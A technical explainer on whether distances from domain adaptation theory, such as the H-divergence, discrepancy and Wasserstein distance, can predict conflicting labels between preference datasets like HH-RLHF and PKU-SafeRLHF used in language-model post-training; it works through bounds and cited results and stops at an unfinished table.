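# Measuring distance between preference datasets to anticipate value conflict in post-training

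## What is a preference dataset, and when do two of them conflict?

A preference dataset is a collection of prompts, each with two or more candidate responses and a label that records which response people preferred. Developers of language models use these datasets in post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model, which can only continue text, into an assistant. They often use several, such as one to make the model helpful and another to make it safe. The people who labelled one may have wanted something quite different from the people who labelled the other. Domain adaptation, a neighbouring field, studies how a model trained on one kind of data performs on another, and its researchers measure how far apart two datasets are. It is an open question whether a similar measure can be used to predict, before any training, that two preference datasets will push a model toward opposite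 behaviours.

When a user types "I'm struggling with a loss," one reply might mention the strength that faith can bring, while another might leave religion out and remind the user that healing takes time. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) describes two hypothetical groups of users with opposite preferences between these replies. Real annotators disagree in much the same way. In one example from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2024), the prompt asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response rejects the idea, the other lists some ways, and the annotators could not agree on which was better.

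A developer who trains a model on both groups' labels would want to know in advance which group it will disappoint. The choice of raters does affect the resulting model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses from a shared pool, then fine-tuned separate models on the ratings of different social groups. On measures of emotional awareness and toxicity, models trained on the ratings of liberal, white and female participants scored 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points better than models trained on those of conservative, Black and male participants, respectively. These gaps are modest, but they come from changing only who did the rating.

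Finding this out by training is slow and costly. Seven datasets make 21 pairs, and training on each pair as a mixture and in both possible orders takes 63 runs, even without varying the proportions. Labels also cost money. Zhang, Milli and their co-authors paid annotators between $28 and $90 an hour for a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Computing a distance on a pilot batch of labels could, in principle, save much of the cost of both training and labeling.

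### How a preference dataset comes about

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, break the making of a preference dataset into three steps. Write x for a prompt, y_A and y_B for two responses to it, and c for the label, which is 1 if the annotator prefers y_A and 0 if the annotator prefers y_B. Then

$$\Pr(x, y_A, y_B, c) = \Pr(x)\cdot \Pr(y_A, y_B \mid x)\cdot \Pr(c \mid x, y_A, y_B).$$

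The first factor is the distribution of prompts, meaning what people ask about and how often. The second is the distribution of responses given the prompt, which depends mostly on which language models wrote them and with what settings. The third is the distribution of labels given the prompt and both responses. Labels are probabilistic because two annotators, or one annotator on two days, may choose differently.

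*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety dataset of the same name, which shows how many decisions go into each factor. One language model wrote 63.6% of the prompts, following guidelines for 19 categories of harm, and another wrote 14.0%. The researchers had their models answer each prompt once at default settings and ten more times with more randomness, then kept good-quality answers that were not too alike. More than 28 annotators worked jointly with AI to label the responses. Each pair of responses in the main part of the data has two labels, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness.

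The factorisation also separates measurable preferences from expressed ones. Movva and colleagues call a feature a measurable preference if it varies between the two responses in a pair, and an expressed preference if it predicts the label. If both replies to the grieving user are always secular, the labels can't show whether annotators would have preferred a religious one.

### From labels to a trained model

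To learn from comparisons, a developer needs an assumption that links choices to quality. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which supposes that every response has a score, or reward, r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two scores:

$$\Pr(y_A \succ y_B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_A) - r(x, y_B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

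The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance, a difference of 1 gives about 73%, and a difference of 3 about 95%.

A reward model is a network trained to produce these scores. For each comparison, y_w is the response the annotator chose and y_l is the one they rejected. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), which pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer then trains the language model to write responses that get high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model, normally the language model from before this stage.

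Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to skip the separate reward model. They started from a known result: the language model π that best trades reward against that penalty has a closed form, in which π(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Turned around, this expresses the reward through the language model itself:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

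Z(x) is a normalising sum over all possible responses and is far too expensive to compute. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from another, and the Bradley-Terry model needs nothing except differences. Write s_θ(x, y) for the part that survives, with the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π:

$$s_\theta(x, y) = \beta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x).$$

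Putting s_θ into the reward-model loss gives the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D}\big[-\log \sigma\big(s_\theta(x, y_w) - s_\theta(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

D is the preference dataset, and 𝔼 is the average over its comparisons. π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters θ, gives response y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under the frozen reference model. The positive number β sets how strongly the method keeps the model near the reference. The quantity inside σ, the reward margin, measures how much more strongly the trained model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. It is zero when both models favour the chosen response equally strongly.

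A developer with two datasets can pool them and minimise the loss on the mixture (combined training), or train on one and then the other (sequential training). Sequential training requires some care in choosing the reference model. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, a study of sequential DPO, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) used the model from the end of the first stage as the training reference for the second. For evaluation, they measured every reward margin against the original base model so that margins from different stages would be comparable.

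Suppose the same comparison appears in both datasets with opposite labels, and a fraction α of its copies in the mixture favour response A. This loss is smallest when the model's implied probability of preferring A equals α, which makes the margin in A's favour log(α/(1 − α)). When the shares are equal, the margin is zero, so the model keeps whatever preference it started with. In sequential training, the second stage has no opposing labels to balance its own, so they keep moving the margin in their direction until the stage ends.

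### Four ways for two datasets to differ

Two datasets can differ in any of the three factors. Their label distributions can differ in which response people prefer and in how consistently they prefer it.

A difference in prompts is the easiest to see. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) gave crowdworkers two separate tasks. In one, people asked a model for help with ordinary text-based work and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour, for instance by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful reply. The resulting dataset, HH-RLHF, has a helpful part and a harmless part. Bhandari and colleagues compared the two and found that only 0.86% of prompts overlapped and that no pair of replies appeared in both with opposite labels.

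Training on one part still made the model worse on the other. Bhandari and colleagues measured the share of held-out pairs on which a trained model favours the chosen response more than the base model did, so 50% means no change. The share was 38.1% for helpful pairs after DPO on the harmless part alone, and 41.1% for harmless pairs after DPO on the helpful part alone. This is a behavioural tradeoff, in which a gain on one measured behaviour accompanies a loss on another, and it occurred even though no labels were flipped.

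If fewer than one prompt in a hundred appears in both datasets, a search for flipped pairs on identical text can check very few comparisons, so finding none doesn't show that the datasets agree. A request for lock-picking tips in one dataset and a request for help with a stuck door in the other may pose nearly the same choice between a cautious reply and a full one, even though they share no sentences. Matching similar comparisons as well as identical ones might reveal opposite labels that the search missed.

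The responses in a preference dataset matter because annotators can only choose among the ones they see. Zhang, Milli and their co-authors tested this by generating candidate replies in several ways for the same prompts, taken from PRISM, a preference dataset built around conversations about values. An AI judge then labelled every set by the same rule, for example "prefer the more traditional reply". When the candidates were independent samples from ordinary models, fine-tuning barely changed the model, and its win rate against the original stayed close to chance. When a single model was instead instructed to write four replies representing diverse values, the win rates rose to roughly 70–90%. So two datasets with identical prompts and an identical labelling rule can produce very different models. A dataset whose responses never vary along some dimension also doesn't train the model to maintain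 its behaviour on that dimension, which may make that behaviour easier for other data to change.

From here on, "label conflict" means different labels on the same or equivalent comparisons. The clearest case is in *Safe RLHF*, where Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) built a helpfulness dataset and a harmlessness dataset over the same question-answer pairs. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. Response A refuses and mentions the legal risks, while response B is complete and well organised. The expected helpfulness label is B over A, and the expected harmlessness label is A over B. The same annotators apply both criteria in turn, so the conflict does not come from disagreement between two groups of people.

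In the harmlessness dataset of Dai and colleagues, the field that normally holds the preferred response holds the more harmful one. In this example, both files would therefore list response B as the "winner", and a program that matched the fields would report agreement where the preferences conflict. A distance that uses labels is meaningful only after someone has checked that the labels run in the same direction in both datasets.

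Groups of raters can also differ without their preference labels conflicting, because labels conflict only when the groups rank responses in a different order. Ali and colleagues found that male participants rated responses as 18% less toxic than female participants did. If the men's toxicity scores had been lower by the same amount for every response, the ranking of any two responses, and the preference label derived from it, would have been the same for both groups.

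Datasets can also differ in noise and signal strength. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if annotators accidentally pick the worse of two responses 10% of the time, the best-fitting score difference is about 2.2. At 40%, it falls to about 0.4. The annotators' values are the same in both cases, but the second dataset gives a much weaker signal of them. Similar gaps occur in practice. Bhandari and colleagues trained the same base model with the same settings on two harmlessness datasets, and the average reward margin on held-out harmless pairs was 14.071 with PKU-SafeRLHF but only 0.925 with HH-RLHF. When two datasets differ this much, the stronger one may well determine the model's behaviour even if the weaker one does not contradict it.

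Noise and conflict are hard to tell apart from the labels alone. If annotators split 70 to 30 on a pair, they may hold two settled opinions, or they may share one opinion and often label carelessly. The Bradley-Terry model gives the same score difference in both cases. *Diverging Preferences* is the best evidence that much of the disagreement is real. It examined two datasets in which several people had labelled each pair, and found substantive disagreement in 39% of the comparisons in one and 24% in the other. In a sample of these disagreements sorted by cause, factors such as length, level of detail or an underspecified request influenced more than three quarters.

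Standard training hides this disagreement because developers commonly reduce several labels to a majority vote before training the reward model. In the same study, one reward model trained this way scored the two responses almost as far apart when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. The average gap was 1.34 points where some annotators strongly preferred one response and some the other, and 1.57 points where annotators agreed.

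### Three meanings of "conflict"

People may mean any of three things when they say that two preference datasets conflict, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

People who say that two preference datasets conflict may mean that the datasets contain opposite labels for the same or equivalent comparisons. Anyone can check the data for this before training, given a way to decide which comparisons are equivalent.

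People who say two preference datasets conflict may mean that no single model fits both well. This is guaranteed when the datasets give opposite labels to identical comparisons, because whichever response the model ranks higher, it disagrees with one of the labels. That is why Dai and colleagues trained separate scoring models for helpfulness and harm. But a model can also fail to fit both datasets because it isn't flexible enough, even when there are no opposite labels. So this kind of conflict depends on the set of models the developer can choose from as well as on the data. Domain adaptation theory measures it with the joint error, which is the lowest sum of errors on the two datasets that any one model in the set can reach.

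Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness data did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. But a reward model trained on a mixture of the two learned both, and larger models did better on both and were less sensitive to the proportions of the mixture. Despite the apparent contradiction between the datasets, a single model could satisfy both reasonably well.

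Developers care about the last meaning, that the model has lost a behaviour somebody wanted after training. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), for example, a model trained with DPO on harmlessness data alone gave harmless responses 90.38% of the time but had a helpfulness win rate of only 35.90%. With helpfulness data alone, the win rate was 77.23% and the harmless rate 38.46%. This kind of loss depends partly on the data. It also depends on the starting model, the training method, the order of the stages and the tests the developer runs, none of which can be seen in the datasets.

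The central question is whether a measure of opposite labels, or of how badly the best single model fits both datasets, predicts the loss of behaviour after training. This matters in practice because developers routinely mix public datasets, and Movva and colleagues found, across seven of them, that some reward features that others penalise. HH-RLHF suggests that the answer may not be a simple yes. Its two parts have no opposite labels between them, and one reward model can learn both, but a language model trained on either part alone still gets worse at what the other part rewards.

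## What does domain adaptation theory measure and guarantee?

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) analyzes when a predictor trained on one kind of data, the source, will also do well on another, the target. In its opening example, a company trains a spam filter on its current users' email and then gives it to a new user whose mail looks different. With two preference datasets, the matching problem is to bound how often a model that has learned one dataset's labels will mispredict the other's.

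### Preference datasets as domains

In this theory, a domain consists of a distribution D over inputs and a labelling function f, which gives the probability that each input's label is 1. For preference data, an input is a comparison z = (x, y₁, y₂), made up of a prompt and two responses in random order, and its label is 1 if the first response was preferred. In the factorisation of Movva and colleagues, the prompt and response distributions together make up D, and the label distribution is f.

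The random order matters because many files list the chosen response first. If a researcher kept that order, every label would be 1, and a predictor could score perfectly without using the text.

A hypothesis h is a predictor that outputs 0 or 1 for each input, and the hypothesis class H is the set of predictors the learner can choose from. Every reward model r supplies one such predictor: h(z) = 1 if r(x, y₁) is greater than r(x, y₂). A language model trained with DPO supplies one too, with its implied reward s_θ in place of r. The error of h on the source domain is

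$$\varepsilon_S(h) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_S}\,|h(z) - f_S(z)|.$$

If 70% of annotators would choose the first response and h picks it too, that comparison contributes 0.3 to the average. The target error ε_T(h) is defined the same way. ε_S(h, h′) is the share of source comparisons on which h and h′ disagree.

By this definition, the 38.1% accuracy that Bhandari and colleagues measured on helpful pairs after training on harmless ones is a target error of 0.619. A useful theory would bound such an error before anyone trained the model.

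### A first bound

The simplest way to compare two distributions is total variation, which Ben-David and colleagues write with a factor of 2:

$$d_1(D_S, D_T) = 2\sup_{B}\,\big|\Pr_{D_S}[B] - \Pr_{D_T}[B]\big|.$$

Here B runs over all (measurable) sets of inputs, and the supremum picks out the set whose probability differs most between the two domains. The result is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that don't overlap. Theorem 1 then holds for any predictor h:

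$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + d_1(D_S, D_T) + \min\big\{\mathbb{E}_{D_S}|f_S - f_T|,\ \mathbb{E}_{D_T}|f_S - f_T|\big\}.$$

The proof changes one part of the domain at a time. It starts with the error of h on source inputs with source labels. Replacing the source labels with the target's labelling rule changes the error by at most the average of |f_S − f_T| over the source inputs. Replacing the source inputs with target inputs then changes it by at most d₁. Reversing the two steps gives the same bound with |f_S − f_T| averaged over the target inputs, so the bound can use the smaller of the two averages.

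That label average directly measures label conflict, meaning how far apart two groups' preferences are, on average, over the same comparisons. To estimate it, a developer would need one group's labels on the other group's data. Ben-David and colleagues expected the difference to be small, and they focused on d₁. That expectation is reasonable for spam, where users mostly agree on what counts as spam, but much less reasonable for a helpfulness dataset and a harmlessness dataset.

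Total variation is hard to estimate for free text. Two samples almost never contain the same comparison, even when they come from the same source, so a naive estimate would be close to 2 for nearly any pair of datasets. Total variation also counts every difference between the inputs, including differences that would not change the output of any predictor in H.

### Training a classifier to tell datasets apart

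The H-divergence addresses both problems by considering only the sets of inputs that some predictor in H can pick out:

$$d_{H}(D_S, D_T) = 2\sup_{h \in H}\,\big|\Pr_{D_S}[h(z)=1] - \Pr_{D_T}[h(z)=1]\big|.$$

Estimating it takes no preference labels. Draw equally many comparisons from each dataset, mark those from the source with 0 and those from the target with 1, and train a classifier from H to predict the mark. Let e be the lowest error rate any classifier in H reaches on this balanced sample. The best classifier outputs 1 more often on target inputs than on source inputs, and the difference between the two frequencies is 1 − 2e. The estimated divergence is therefore

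$$\hat d_{H} = 2(1 - 2e).$$

A classifier that does no better than chance has an error e of 0.5, which gives a divergence of 0. An error of 0.05 gives 1.8, and perfect separation gives 2. This estimate is also called the proxy A-distance.

Preference datasets are probably easy to separate. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compares several that supposedly capture the same value. In HelpSteer3, a helpfulness dataset, the average prompt is 565 tokens long and the average preferred response is 389. In the helpful part of HH-RLHF, the averages are 162 and 56. A classifier that only counted tokens could probably tell which dataset many of these comparisons came from, and a divergence near 1.8 would then reflect length rather than what the annotators wanted.

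### The HΔH-divergence and Theorem 2

What matters for transfer is whether predictors that look interchangeable on one dataset come apart on the other. The HΔH-divergence measures this:

$$d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) = 2\sup_{h,h' \in H}\,\big|\varepsilon_S(h,h') - \varepsilon_T(h,h')\big|.$$

Suppose one reward model ranks responses by length and another ranks them by politeness. In the first dataset, the longer response is always the more polite one, so the models never disagree. In the second, they disagree on 40% of comparisons. The HΔH-divergence between the datasets is then at least 0.8. A developer who trains only on the first dataset can't tell whether annotators were rewarding length or politeness, which matters a great deal on the second.

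The theory also needs some predictor that does well on both domains. Ben-David and colleagues define the ideal joint hypothesis h\* as the member of H with the lowest sum of errors, and the joint error λ as that sum, λ = ε_S(h\*) + ε_T(h\*). If even h\* does badly, training on the source offers little hope of a good target predictor. Leaving sampling aside for the moment, Theorem 2 holds for every h in H:

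$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.$$

The proof rests on the triangle inequality for errors. If two predictors give different answers on an input, any third predictor must differ from at least one of them. So the disagreement between two predictors can't exceed the sum of their disagreements with a third. Using h\* as the third,

$$\begin{aligned}
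\varepsilon_T(h) &\le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h, h^*) \\
&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_S(h, h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) \\
&\le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) \\
&= \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(D_S, D_T) + \lambda.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line follows from the triangle inequality on the target. The second replaces the disagreement between h and h\* on the target with their disagreement on the source, which by definition adds at most half the HΔH-divergence. The third follows from the triangle inequality on the source, and the last combines the two errors of h\* into λ. Ben-David and colleagues also prove a version for training on weighted mixtures of the two domains.

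The theorem guarantees a small target error when the source error, the divergence and λ are all small. When the divergence or λ is large, the target error may be large or small. For sequential training, a developer can treat the second dataset as the source and the first as the target. Small values would then guarantee that the final model still ranks most of the first dataset's pairs correctly. Large values wouldn't be evidence that accuracy on those pairs has dropped unless experiments show that the two usually occur together. The guarantee would also cover only the ranking of responses already in the dataset, which may be unlike the responses that the trained model writes.

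In ordinary domain adaptation, λ is hard to estimate because the target has few labels or none. Ben-David and colleagues assumed it was negligible in their experiments on product reviews. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) tabulates the bounds in this literature and marks most of them as containing a term that can't be estimated from the available data. λ is easier to estimate for two preference datasets because both have labels. Training one model on both and adding its two held-out errors gives a rough estimate, which is usually too high because training seldom finds the best predictor in H.

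Even so, noise raises λ as well as conflict. Suppose annotators split 70 to 30 on every comparison, and a developer compares a dataset with an exact copy of itself. The best predictor has an error of 0.3 on each, so λ is 0.6 even though the datasets don't conflict. Theorem 2 then guarantees only that the target error is at most 0.9, for a predictor whose true target error is 0.3. Subtracting each dataset's own lowest error from λ gives the excess joint error, which in this example is 0.6 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.

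### Why the classifier is only an approximation

Theorem 2 contains the HΔH-divergence, but the dataset classifier estimates the H-divergence. Finding the classifier with the lowest error is computationally hard, even for linear classifiers, so a trained classifier usually has a somewhat higher error, which makes the estimate too low. The H-divergence is also no larger than the HΔH-divergence whenever H contains a predictor that always outputs 0, since any h disagrees with that predictor exactly where h outputs 1. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is therefore a lower bound on a quantity for which the theorem requires an upper bound.

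If H consists of the rankings that reward models produce, the H-divergence between any two preference datasets is zero. The two responses in each comparison appear in random order, and swapping them flips the output of any h in H, so h outputs 1 on half of the comparisons in every dataset (ignoring ties). The HΔH-divergence can be nonzero, because two reward models that disagree about a pair of responses still disagree after the swap.

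In practice, the dataset classifier has to come from another class, such as linear classifiers on a language model's internal features, and its score has no fixed relation to the divergence in Theorem 2. The score is too high if the datasets differ in formatting that doesn't affect how any reward model ranks responses. It is too low if the comparisons on which two reward models disagree form a pattern too complicated for a linear classifier to detect.

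### How many examples the guarantee needs

The full version of Theorem 2 uses a divergence estimated from samples and pays for this with an extra term. With m′ unlabelled inputs from each domain, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ once it includes

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2d\,\log(2m') + \log(2/\delta)}{m'}}.$$

The number d is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of H, the size of the largest set of inputs that predictors in H can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier, it is the number of features plus one. The bound includes d because a flexible classifier finds differences between samples by chance. For example, a linear classifier on 4,096 features can separate almost any 4,097 points into any two groups. If all the points came from the same dataset, the estimated divergence would be 2 even though the true divergence is 0.

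Those 4,096 features are what a linear probe would take from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the open model that Le and colleagues used for some of their reward models. With 100,000 comparisons from each dataset and δ = 0.05, the sampling term is

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2 \cdot 4097 \cdot \log(200{,}000) + \log 40}{100{,}000}} \approx 4.0.$$

An error can't exceed 1, so a bound of 4 plus other positive terms is vacuous. With the 233,319 comparisons that Zhang, Milli and their co-authors collected, the term would still be about 2.7. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 260 million comparisons from each dataset. Reaching 0.1 with only 100,000 comparisons would require shrinking the class to a VC dimension of about 2, which is one feature and a threshold. Fine-tuning the whole network instead of training a linear probe makes the class much richer and the bound even looser.

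The accuracy losses that developers want to predict are small by comparison. Le and colleagues trained reward models on the original labels of one dataset and tested them on another in the same category, using three helpfulness and three harmlessness datasets. On average, these models were 5.22 percentage points less accurate than models trained on the test dataset's own labels. A sampling term of 4 is more than 75 times that gap. Le and colleagues also caution that prompts, response styles and labelling policies changed together in their tests, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of any one of them.

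Testing the dataset classifier on fresh comparisons avoids most of the sampling problem. For a single classifier fixed in advance, 100,000 fresh comparisons per dataset are enough to estimate each output frequency to within about half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. But the result is again only a lower bound on the divergence, since some other classifier might separate the datasets better. This makes it easy to show that two datasets are far apart, but the theorem requires them to be close, which is extremely hard to show.

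### Related distances

Other researchers have tried to make the distance more general, easier to compute or less wasteful. Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation*, introduced the discrepancy distance, which allows any loss function L:

$$\mathrm{disc}_L(D_S, D_T) = \max_{h,h' \in H}\,\big|L_S(h,h') - L_T(h,h')\big|.$$

L_S(h, h′) is the average loss between the outputs of h and h′ on source inputs. If the loss is 1 for a disagreement and 0 otherwise, the discrepancy is half the HΔH-divergence. With a squared loss, the discrepancy can compare reward models' scores as well as the winners they pick. Mansour and colleagues also replaced the VC dimension with Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the predictors in a class can fit random labels on the actual sample. This makes the sampling terms tighter, but they are still loose for a class that fits random labels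 easily.

Their bound also handles noise differently. Write h_S\* and h_T\* for the best predictors on the source and on the target. For a loss that is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality,

$$L_T(h, f_T) \le L_T(h_T^*, f_T) + L_S(h, h_S^*) + \mathrm{disc}_L(D_S, D_T) + L_S(h_S^*, h_T^*).$$

In the earlier example of a dataset and its exact copy, with annotators split 70 to 30, every term on the right is zero for the best predictor except the unavoidable error of 0.3. The bound therefore equals the true error, whereas Theorem 2 gave 0.9. Neither bound is tighter in every case, but for preference data this one has the advantage of a separate term for conflict, L_S(h_S\*, h_T\*), which is the disagreement on source comparisons between the two datasets' best models.

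In lecture slides also titled *Domain Adaptation*, Mohri later relaxed the bound so that any two predictors in H can take the place of h_S\* and h_T\*. Using a single predictor g for both gives

$$L_T(h, f_T) \le L_T(g, f_T) + L_S(h, g) + \mathrm{disc}_L(D_S, D_T).$$

This may explain how the two parts of HH-RLHF can pull a model in different directions without any opposite labels. Let g be a reward model that has learned both parts, like the one Bai and colleagues trained. If a model trained only on the harmless part mostly agrees with g on harmless comparisons but does far worse than g on helpful ones, the discrepancy between the two parts must be large. The harmless comparisons don't determine how a model should rank the helpful ones, so a model trained on them alone can rank the helpful ones badly. This explanation is tentative because Bai and colleagues trained separate reward models,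 while Bhandari and colleagues measured the loss in language models trained with DPO.

Searching over all pairs of predictors is difficult. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Theory and Algorithm for Domain Adaptation*, fix one of the two. Their disparity discrepancy for a given predictor h is

$$d_{h,H}(D_S, D_T) = \sup_{h' \in H}\,\big(\varepsilon_T(h',h) - \varepsilon_S(h',h)\big).$$

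A developer who already has a reward model for the first dataset could approximate this by training another model to agree with it on the first dataset and disagree with it as often as possible on the second. If training produces such a model, the first dataset leaves many preferences in the second undetermined. Zhang, Liu and colleagues also define a version with a margin loss, which counts a correct prediction as partly wrong when the right answer wins by too little. For a reward model, their margin would be half the difference between the two responses' scores. The margin version is asymmetric, so swapping source and target can change its value. Its bound still contains a λ.

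Maximum mean discrepancy and the Wasserstein distance leave the hypothesis class out of the definition. Both look for a function whose average differs as much as possible between the two datasets, but they draw it from a generic family of smooth functions. For maximum mean discrepancy the family comes from a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and the squared distance works out as

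$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(z,z') + \mathbb{E}\,k(w,w') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(z,w),$$

where z and z′ are independent draws from the source, and w and w′ are independent draws from the target. It compares the average similarity within each dataset to the average similarity across them, and computing it involves no training.

The Wasserstein distance is the least total cost of moving one distribution onto the other, where cost is probability mass times distance moved. An equivalent formula is

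$$W_1(D_S, D_T) = \sup_{\|g\|_{L} \le 1}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_S}[g(z)] - \mathbb{E}_{D_T}[g(z)],$$

with g running over functions that never change faster than the distance between inputs. Unlike total variation, it stays informative when the datasets share no inputs, because near misses cost less than distant ones. For text, "near" depends on the features in which someone chooses to measure distance.

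Wu and Choudhury (2025), in *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, bring the Wasserstein distance to preference data. For a reward model r whose score changes at most K times as fast as its input, they state the bound

$$\varepsilon_T(r) \le \varepsilon_S(r) + \tfrac{K}{2}\,W_1(\mu_S, \mu_T),$$

where the errors are now soft ones based on the logistic function, and μ_S and μ_T are the distributions of single prompts with single responses. There is no λ, because Wu and Choudhury assume that one true reward function governs both domains. That assumption rules out value conflict from the start. The choice of single responses is also a weakness, since two datasets can contain the same responses matched against different rivals. The distance between them would be zero even though the comparisons are different.

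Their experiments fit the assumption of a shared labelling rule to varying degrees. In one, they trained a reward model on English preferences while pushing its internal features for English and foreign-language text closer together. Accuracy on comparisons translated into Korean, Thai and Chinese rose from 0.621 to 0.661. The two domains share a labelling rule here because a translated comparison keeps its original label. They also tried to transfer ratings of short argument fragments to long student essays. Matching the inputs worked much less well than training on target labels in that case, with a correlation to human scores of 0.577, against 0.857 for a model trained on the essays' own scores.

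### Can a vacuous bound still rank pairs of datasets?

A distance can rank pairs of datasets correctly even if its numerical value is not meaningful. A developer with 21 possible pairs could then train on only the few that look most dangerous. Ben-David and colleagues used distances this way because they had far too little data for Theorem 2 to give meaningful numbers. They trained linear classifiers to tell apart Amazon reviews of different kinds of products, such as books, electronics and clothing. The resulting distances correlated well with the loss from training a sentiment classifier on one kind of review and testing it on another.

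Later results are mixed. Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues (2020) compared 12 measures across 130 pairings of source and target in three language tasks in *Domain Divergences*. The table shows how strongly some of these measures correlate with the drop in performance on the new domain. Jensen-Shannon divergence, which here compares how often each word appears in the two datasets, takes the least computation of the measures that tracked this drop.

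| Measure | Part-of-speech tagging | Named entity recognition | Sentiment analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset classifier | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (best kernel for each task) | 0.402 | 0.495 | 0.623 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0.378 | 0.463 | 0.448 |
| Cosine distance | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

No measure performed best in every setting, and a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in performance drops. That might be enough to decide which pairs to test first, but it isn't enough to justify skipping the tests.

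The results also depend heavily on the task. *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts* (2023) correlates Jensen-Shannon divergence with how far a model falls short of one trained on the target domain. For fine-tuned models, the correlation was 0.73 in sentiment analysis, 0.16 in natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another) and 0.02 in question answering. Ben-David and colleagues illustrated their theory on sentiment analysis, so their encouraging result may not carry over to other tasks.

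*UDALM* (2021) compared four ways of training a sentiment model, averaging results over twelve pairs of domains, and found no correlation between the classifier-based distance and target performance. The method with the lowest target error hardly reduced the distance at all. This shows that a model can do well without bringing the domains closer together. Because the methods were compared on the same pairs of domains, the result doesn't test whether distant pairs transfer worse than close ones.

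All of this evidence is indirect for preference datasets. Kashyap and colleagues explicitly assumed that the labelling rule stays the same across domains, as it roughly does for product reviews, where people judge whether a review is positive by much the same standard for a book as for a blender. Their correlations therefore reflect how much a change of inputs hurts performance when labellers agree, and may not apply to preference datasets that differ because their labellers disagree.

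## Why can two datasets look alike and still conflict?

Two datasets can have similar prompts and responses but conflict because their annotators preferred different responses. An input divergence, which is any distance computed from prompts and responses without the preference labels, does not measure this conflict. If a developer replaced every label in a dataset, its input divergence from any other dataset would stay the same.

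In *Lecture 2* of a short course on transfer learning, Feng and Tian (2024) call a change in the inputs "covariate shift" and a change in the labels given to the same inputs "posterior drift". Ben-David and colleagues expected little posterior drift in tasks like part-of-speech tagging, where the right answers depend on general properties of language. But whether a chatbot should give a full or a cautious answer depends on what its annotators value.

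### Three constructed cases

Suppose a developer copies a preference dataset and reverses every label in the copy. Both files contain the same text, so any divergence computed from the inputs alone is 0. But any predictor that gets a comparison right in one file gets it wrong in the other, so its error rates on the two files always add up to 1. The lowest combined error any model can reach, λ, is therefore also 1.

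If the developer reverses only 30% of the labels, the input divergence is still 0. Any predictor will get each reversed comparison wrong in one file or the other, so λ is at least 0.30. The average error on an equal mixture of the two files is half the summed error, so no model can get below 15%.

The excess joint error also depends on which labels the developer reverses. If the developer reverses the labels of all the medical questions, a separate model for each file could be right every time, and the excess joint error is 0.30. If the developer picks the labels at random, no model can predict the reversals on fresh comparisons, so even a model trained on the copy alone has an error of about 0.30 on those comparisons. The excess joint error is then about 0, because the reversals are noise.

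Two datasets can also look different without conflicting. Suppose one contains questions about Python code and the other contains requests for wedding toasts, and the annotators of both prefer whichever response does what the user asked. A classifier can tell the prompts apart almost perfectly, so the estimated divergence is close to 2. But a reward model that scores how well a response follows the request would do well on both, so λ is small.

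| Pair of datasets | Input divergence | Joint error λ | Error on the second dataset of a model that fits the first perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
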